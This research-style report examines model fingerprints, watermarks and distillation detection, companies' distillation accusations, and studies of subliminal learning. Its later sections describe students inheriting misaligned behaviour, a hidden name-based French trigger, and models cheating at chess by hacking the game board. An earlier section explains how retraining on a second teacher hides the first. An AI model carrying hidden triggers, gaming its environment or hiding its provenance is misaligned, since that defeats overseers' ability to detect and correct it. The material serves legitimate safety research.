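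Filtering out 25% of the patterns produced false accusations against either 13 or all 19 of the mathematics students, depending on how the researchers set the threshold. Filtering out 10%, 15% or 50% produced none. Jang and colleagues describe 10% to 15% as a stable range, and it worked in all their groups. I would still want to see it work on new teachers before relying on it to accuse anyone.

The researchers also checked whether sampling settings could explain the result, since the teachers had used different ones. They regenerated the training text with the same settings for all three teachers and trained new students on it. All 19 students moved closer to their own teacher than to any other candidate. For 17 of them, the researchers could swap the teachers' labels to test whether another matching fitted as well. The true matching was the best of 15,552, which gives a p-value of about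 0.00006. This is strong evidence that the students in this experiment took on their teachers' habits, but the p-value isn't the probability that an accusation against a particular company is wrong.

### What later training removes

Reinforcement learning seems to leave much of a teacher's fingerprint in place. Jang and colleagues followed thirteen families of public models with five different teachers and measured how much closer each model was to its main known teacher than to the average of the other candidates. This gap grew after training on the teacher's text. On both sets of mathematics prompts, it stayed above its original level in all 21 later versions, which had gone through preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or, in one case, more training on text.

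This measure is less demanding than identifying the teacher, because a model can move toward its teacher and still be closer to another candidate. Some models also have several teachers. Dream-7B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens instead of going from left to right, was trained on replies from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and moved toward both. A test that identifies only one teacher would therefore give an incomplete answer.

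Training a student on another teacher's text hides the original teacher much more effectively. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them again on 800 replies from a different teacher. The table shows how often SCOUT named the new teacher.

| Progress through the second training | Students attributed to the new teacher |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16 of 36 |
| 10% | 29 of 36 |
| 15% | 33 of 36 |
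| 25% and later | 36 of 36 |

In a similar experiment with 18 students and 1,000 replies, the researchers removed the new teacher from the pool to see whether SCOUT could still find the old one. It found the old teacher for all 18 students after 2% of the second training and for 15 after 5%. By the end, it found the old teacher for only six, the number expected from random guessing among the three remaining candidates.

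When a student trains on a new teacher's text, its probabilities move toward that teacher's because matching them minimizes the cross-entropy loss. In typical reinforcement learning, by contrast, the student writes its own answers and training makes the more successful ones more likely. An existing habit can therefore survive if it doesn't affect which answers succeed.

A developer could use this to hide where a model's abilities came from. When the second teacher was stronger than the first, the students' median accuracy on two mathematics tests rose by about 14 percentage points, so hiding the first teacher doesn't have to make the student worse. However, the experiments didn't include students trained only on the second teacher, so it's unclear whether training on the first still helped.

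A failure to find a teacher therefore doesn't clear a developer of having used one. Jang and colleagues also show that no test of a student's text can distinguish two training histories that produce the same distribution of text. The same limit applies to telling two models apart.

### Why resemblance doesn't prove training

An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how easily resemblance can mislead. They repeatedly trained a classifier on text from five of six models, then used it to label text from the sixth. The correct label was never an option, so the label it gave only showed which of the five models the text most resembled.

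A classifier trained without Grok's replies labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's. Claude's and Gemini's replies also tended to get the ChatGPT label. If many different models resemble ChatGPT in this way, the Grok result is only weak evidence that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's output.

To use resemblance to a teacher as evidence that a model trained on the teacher's text, a tester needs to know how often models that didn't train on that text show the same resemblance. Suppose 90% of models trained on ChatGPT's text would mostly get the ChatGPT label, but so would 60% of other models. Getting the label would then multiply the odds that a model had trained on ChatGPT's text by only 1.5.

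Resemblance also doesn't show which model learned from the other. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without ChatGPT, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's replies to Microsoft's Phi-4. For DeepSeek, the share was 76.0%. The version of ChatGPT they used, GPT-4o, came out before Phi-4, so it can't have learned from Phi-4. But Phi-4 trained on a large amount of generated text, which might explain the resemblance.

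There are several ways for a model to resemble a teacher that its developer never used:

Many models train on the same web pages and public data sets, which probably makes their natural fingerprints more alike. Developers who hire the same company to write example answers could also end up with similar chatbots.

**Chatbot text on the web.** People post chatbot replies in articles, forums and code repositories, so a developer who collects web pages will pick up some of them. The developer's model then trains on the teacher's text, although nobody has deliberately copied the teacher. Something similar happens if a developer uses a public collection such as UltraChat without checking where the dialogues came from.

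A student's teacher may itself be a student of another model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for Inkling, its own model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's replies. If both claims are true, Inkling could have some of Claude's habits even if Thinking Machines never used a reply from Claude.

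SCOUT performs badly on this last problem. Jang and colleagues tested seven models trained on R1's text, and SCOUT attributed all seven to R1 when the pool had its ten original candidates. When they added the other six R1 students to the pool for each test, SCOUT attributed only one of the seven to R1, and so did every other method that relied on text alone. Another student of the same teacher can easily be a closer match than the teacher. DistillDetect still attributed six of the seven to R1, because it could compare each student with its version from before distillation.

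A pool without siblings has the opposite problem. If a developer trained a model on text from an R1 student, and R1 were the only relative in the pool, the test would probably name R1, which is the right family but the wrong source.

Abstaining is supposed to prevent SCOUT from naming the wrong teacher when the true one isn't in the candidate pool, and it did in the small controlled trials. But Jang and colleagues made SCOUT choose a candidate for every released descendant of R1, so they didn't test abstention on models that other groups had trained further. A company examining a rival's chatbot faces that situation, because it doesn't know whether the true teacher is in the pool or what the rival did after using the teacher's text.

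The most convincing evidence would come from comparing versions of the model from before and after the suspected training. If the model moved toward one candidate teacher much more than toward related models, shared web data would be a poor explanation unless that data had changed too. An outsider can make this comparison with some open models, but rarely with a commercial chatbot.

### What accusers have cited

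Companies' public accusations have relied mostly on a different kind of evidence, which concerns who collected the text.

Liu (2026) reports in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that after DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, OpenAI was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter's description of third-party routers and networks of unauthorised resellers that gave Chinese companies access to OpenAI's models. The letter also describes how these companies combine generated text with data cleaning and preference training. These accounts concern how developers obtain and use text, not a signature in the resulting models.

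Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary traffic, but its prompts were repetitive and focused on particular abilities. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

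| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and coordinating agents |

If these figures are right, they are good evidence that somebody collected a lot of Claude's output in a way that ordinary users don't. They can't show what the companies did with it, and the reports don't describe a comparison between the accused models' text and Claude's. Such a comparison might not have settled the matter. DeepSeek allegedly used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers. A model trained with those grades as a reward would learn what Claude prefers without imitating its sentences, so it might have little of Claude's fingerprint.

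The accusations grew in September 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September. Anthropic separately accused seven laboratories in China. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report, Anthropic cited fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and 151 million exchanges in one operation that it attributed to Alibaba. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, but the short article doesn't describe the evidence.

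China has rejected the claims. The accusers compete with these companies, so they have an interest in the outcome, and Liu notes that Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Outsiders can't check account records that only the accuser holds, but they can query a released model and compare its text with that of other models, so signatures could be useful as independent evidence.

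Signatures could matter even more when a developer buys text instead of collecting it. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts. The teacher's owner would see only normal customers, so its account records might never lead to the developer. A student trained on the logs could still inherit the teacher's habits. A natural fingerprint could give the owner a reason to investigate, but a keyed watermark in the conversations would be much stronger evidence that the student had trained on them, because other chatbots wouldn't share the key.

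## What inherited signatures show about hidden transfer of traits

A student that inherits a watermark has learned something from its training text that nobody could have found by reading it. If this can happen with a harmless pattern of word choices, it might also happen with a tendency to cheat or deceive. The argument from one to the other has five steps:

1. Text sampled from a model carries statistics specific to that model.
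2. Training on the text moves a student toward those statistics.
3. A reader without the key can't see some of them.
4. Reading the text therefore can't establish that it transmits only its visible content.
5. Unwanted dispositions could therefore pass from teacher to student in the same way.

Steps 1 to 4 are sound, with some qualifications, but step 5 doesn't follow from them because a watermark has no behaviour attached to it. The evidence for step 5 comes from separate experiments on *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait.

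### What the first four steps establish

Watermarked text satisfies step 1 by construction. Classifiers can identify which model wrote ordinary text, which is good evidence that ordinary text satisfies it too. The cross-entropy argument supports step 2, as do experiments in which students moved part of the way toward their teachers. However, the cross-entropy argument only covers text like the training text, so it can't predict how a student trained on lists of numbers will answer a question about animals.

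Step 3 depends on how someone inspects the text. A watermarked reply reads as normal prose to a person, but someone with enough replies could work out part of a short-window watermark by counting word pairs. A classifier can also find fingerprints that people overlook.

Step 4 is a modest claim, and a single counterexample is enough to prove it. A reviewer could approve every sentence of a watermarked dataset, and a student trained on it would still acquire preferences that no sentence mentions. Besides reading the text, a developer can examine the teacher beforehand or test the student afterwards.

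### Why step 5 needs its own evidence

A random number generator picks the green list, so the tokens on it have nothing in common. A student that learns to prefer "large" after "in a" therefore gains no new opinion, skill or goal.

An inherited watermark also appears mainly in text similar to the training text. Sander and colleagues found a weaker trace when they tested student models in other languages. A disposition to deceive, by contrast, would be worrying because it could appear in situations that the training text never covered.

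A student model can inherit a watermark without inheriting the behavioral tendencies of the model that wrote the text. Gu and colleagues' student, for example, inherited Llama-2-chat's watermark but not its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

One objection to step 5 is that text with harmless content must be harmless to train on. Inherited watermarks remove that objection, so step 5 remains possible, but they provide little evidence about how likely it is.

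### The original experiments

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to love owls, then asked it for unrelated output, such as more numbers for a list. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, where one prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything else. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.

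*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' student models chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Traits also passed through code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning. In the most worrying version, the teacher model had learned to behave badly in many situations, and its students picked this up from number lists even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that the study appeared in *Nature* on 15 April and that the traits ranged from a love of owls to killing one's husband and eliminating humanity.

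Two checks help show what carried the trait. Shuffling the numbers across all the teacher's replies, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their order, greatly reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. The trait also failed to pass when the student had a different base model, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the lists had contained ordinary references to owls, a different model should have learned from them too.

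### Why a shared base model helps

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights somebody has changed by a small amount $\Delta$, for example by fine-tuning it to love owls. For a given prompt, let $J$ be the matrix of how fast each logit changes as each weight changes. The teacher's logits then differ from the student's by about $v = J\Delta$, and its probabilities differ by

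$$q(k)-p(k) \approx p(k)\,(v_k-\bar v)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_k$, weighted by the student's probabilities $p(k)$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}(q-p)$. The overlap between this step and $\Delta$ is

$$\langle \text{step},\,\Delta\rangle \approx \eta\sum_k p(k)\,(v_k-\bar v)^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about, so on average, training on number lists can't push the student away from the change that made the teacher favor owls. It usually pushes the student at least slightly toward that change.

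The result holds only for small changes, and the overlap may be too weak to affect behaviour. It also gives no guarantee for a student with different starting weights, because $\Delta$ then describes a change to a different network.

In a toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues repeated, a student network picked up its teacher's ability to classify handwritten digits without training on any digit images or labels. The two networks started with the same weights, and each had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten outputs. The student then learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

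### What the student learns

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues used both fine-tuned and prompted teachers. A prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so the calculation above doesn't directly cover prompted teachers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that such a prompt works much like a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour.

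Researchers measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average. During training, the student's activations shifted in a similar direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they added the direction to a model without the instruction, the trait did pass. Undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of the trait, so the direction explains much of the effect but not all.

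The vector also roughly predicted which traits would pass. Across 16 animals, the correlation between how well steering worked and how strongly students acquired the preference was 0.75. Steering and transfer both failed for four animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including rabbits and frogs. However, Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs on the same model by tuning the training, so a failed transfer may only mean that the settings were wrong.

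Researchers also dispute whether the effect occurs outside narrow training conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to training with low-rank adapters instead of updating all the weights. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. With 500,000 lists, a student trained on all its weights also acquired a strong preference for cats. Adapters therefore make the effect much easier to produce, but they aren't necessary.

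Adapters had the opposite effect on watermarks, cutting the inherited bias by almost half in Sander and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps a model can pick up a love of cats through one simple change, but has to learn a separate preference for each window to inherit a watermark. Sander and colleagues didn't retune the learning rate for adapters, though, which could explain part of the difference.

### Transfer between different base models

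Later work has weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on number lists and measured the probability each student gave to the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows how many runs beat every control student and the median gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
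|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of these rows, but the effect is far smaller without a shared model. The gap was narrower within the OLMo family, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the training corpus differed. Many of the strongest Pythia results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

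Larger models show a similar gap. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings.

Ordinary prose can pass a preference from one model family to another more easily, but this may be because the text still hints at the preference. In a method called *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday questions, and a language model that is given the preference removes any answer that hints at it. In a dataset from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A second filtering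 model rejected about half of a sample of these answers, compared with 2% of other answers. When this second model filtered a new dataset, students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often.

### Capabilities, triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a dangerous disposition. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that more complex traits can pass from teacher to student. Each student had the same base model as its teacher.

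| Trait | Training text | Student saw | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random neural network | Word lists and everyday answers | Probabilities | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27, best linear formula |
| Counting letters | Everyday answers | Text only | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6%, student of an ordinary teacher |
| Answering in French after a woman's name | Number lists | Probabilities | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0%, same student after a man's name |
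| Cheating at chess | Number lists | Probabilities | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9%, untrained model |

The first row gives the share of the variation in the network's outputs that each model explained. The network was random, so the student couldn't have learned anything about it beforehand.

In the chess test, a model can beat its computer opponent only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, or from teachers with random steering vectors, hacked in at most 7.3% of games. Training on numbers alone therefore didn't produce the hacking.

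These experiments support step 5 less strongly for distillation on text than the table might suggest. Three of the four students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which carry more information than text. A student trained only on text learned the correct answer format for the random network but none of its predictions. The French trigger passed through text alone, but only when the student was trained on 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000. The final student answered in French after 8.5% of prompts with women's names, down from 17.0% two checkpoints earlier.

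### How the three kinds of inheritance differ

| | Watermark | Natural fingerprint | Subliminal trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Keyed preferences for certain tokens | Habitual words, grammar and formatting | Slight shifts in unrelated text, linked to the trait in the model's weights |
| How testers detect it | Count favoured tokens, using the key | Use a classifier or compare candidate teachers | Test the student's behaviour against a control |
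| Shared base model needed | No | No | For strong transfer, usually |
| Survival under paraphrase | Weak, if someone rewrites the text before training | Partial in the text, less clear in students | Passes through the teacher's own paraphrases; unclear if another model rewrites the text |
| Effect on behaviour | Very little | Mostly style | Can change preferences, skills and actions |

Watermarks pass between different base models because the bias is in the tokens themselves. If the training text contains "large" more often than "big" after a particular sequence of tokens, any student can lower its training loss by copying that preference, whatever its starting weights.

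In subliminal learning, any student can copy a teacher's numbers, but the connection between the numbers and the trait is inside the model. Suppose the instruction to love owls makes a teacher write 87 slightly more often. A student with the same base model may learn this by making the same internal change, which also makes it like owls. A student with a different base can learn to write 87 more often through a change that has nothing to do with owls. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that an OLMo model's own steering vectors made it worse at predicting a Qwen model's numbers.

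A company that secretly trains on a rival's chatbot usually starts from a different base model, so its model may inherit the rival's watermark and habits but relatively little through subliminal learning. Hidden traits are a greater concern when a company trains a model on text from another version of the same model.

A mark can also be a behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested this with two related Qwen models. When the teacher had routinely asked follow-up questions, 99.6% of the student's replies ended with a question mark, compared with 5.1% for a student of the unmarked teacher. Their other experiments showed that the habit also passes between model families. The habit isn't hidden, though, because anyone who reads the training text can see the questions.

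### A signature that changes no noticeable answer

If 25% of predictions would be green by chance, an open-access watermark test on 225,000 predictions can give a p-value of $10^{-10}$ when only about 25.6% are green. That is fewer than two extra green tokens in a 300-token reply, and each might only replace "big" with "large".

The chess experiment produced a similar p-value from a large change in behaviour. Two of the students hacked in 40 of 64 games, while the untrained model hacked in 7 of 64. If these students and the untrained model were equally likely to hack and the games were independent, the probability of a gap at least this large in that direction would be about $7\times10^{-10}$.

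A low p-value is evidence that the student trained on the text, or on something derived from it, but it can't show whether the inherited signature is dangerous. Finding out whether the student's behaviour has changed requires testing that behaviour.

Blank and colleagues found the same gap between detection and behaviour inside the model. Students trained on text from teachers with random steering vectors learned to imitate the vectors' effects on the model's activations, but they didn't acquire a trait because the vectors didn't represent one.

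### A filter that removes every reference

Gisler and colleagues tested a much stricter filter than a list of forbidden words. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a hidden instruction to love an animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model rated almost perfectly faithful, removed any with words related to the animal, and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest.

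Students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for three other animals, though one of those three increases was not statistically significant. Students still acquired the preferences when the teachers paraphrased insults about the animals, such as the claim that dolphins are "vicious bullies", with increases of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant increase, so frequent mentions of the animals don't explain the result.

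The filter could remove every reference to dolphins and still not stop the trait from being passed on. Each sentence has many faithful paraphrases, and the teacher's preference can affect which one it writes, so its choices can carry information about that preference even if no sentence mentions dolphins.

In practice, though, it's hard to know that a filter has removed every reference. Gisler and colleagues had another model recheck samples of the accepted paraphrases, then inspected the ones it flagged by hand. Nine of the paraphrased insults were softened or reversed. They did no broader human check of faithfulness, and the phantom-transfer data show that a filter can miss subtle hints. Training a student with a different base model from the teacher's is a useful but imperfect check. If that student acquires the trait strongly, leftover hints are a likely explanation, but if only a student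 with the teacher's base model does, a subliminal route is more likely.

### Is anything really hidden?

A sceptic could argue that all of this is ordinary imitation. Training makes a student match its teacher's distribution, and a watermark or a preference for owls changes that distribution, so there is no hidden channel to explain.

For watermarks and fingerprints, this seems right. The student model copies preferences that are in the text. A person reading the text normally won't notice them, but someone with the key or a good classifier can find them.

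Tang and colleagues' results also support part of the sceptic's case about subliminal learning. They counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random at those frequencies. In Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40 to 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal in those models lies in how often each number appears. In OLMo models, the lists passed on only 5 to 36%, and Cloud and colleagues' shuffling test suggests that order matters a lot in GPT-4.1 nano.

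However, imitation explains only part of the result. A student could copy its teacher's number lists perfectly without changing its favourite animal, and an unrelated student's favourite mostly doesn't change. It is surprising that learning to imitate one kind of text also changes a student's behaviour in another.

In Scientific American, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said she suspected that the filters had missed meaningful references to the teacher's traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones were associated with a trait. The much weaker transfer to other base models also counts against her explanation in the case of number lists, although she may be partly right about ordinary prose.

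The sceptic has a stronger case about practical importance. Dubiński and colleagues used artificial tasks, and in several experiments they restricted adapters to the attention layers, which isn't standard practice. They describe their results as an existence proof and don't claim to know how much such transfer matters in commercial training.
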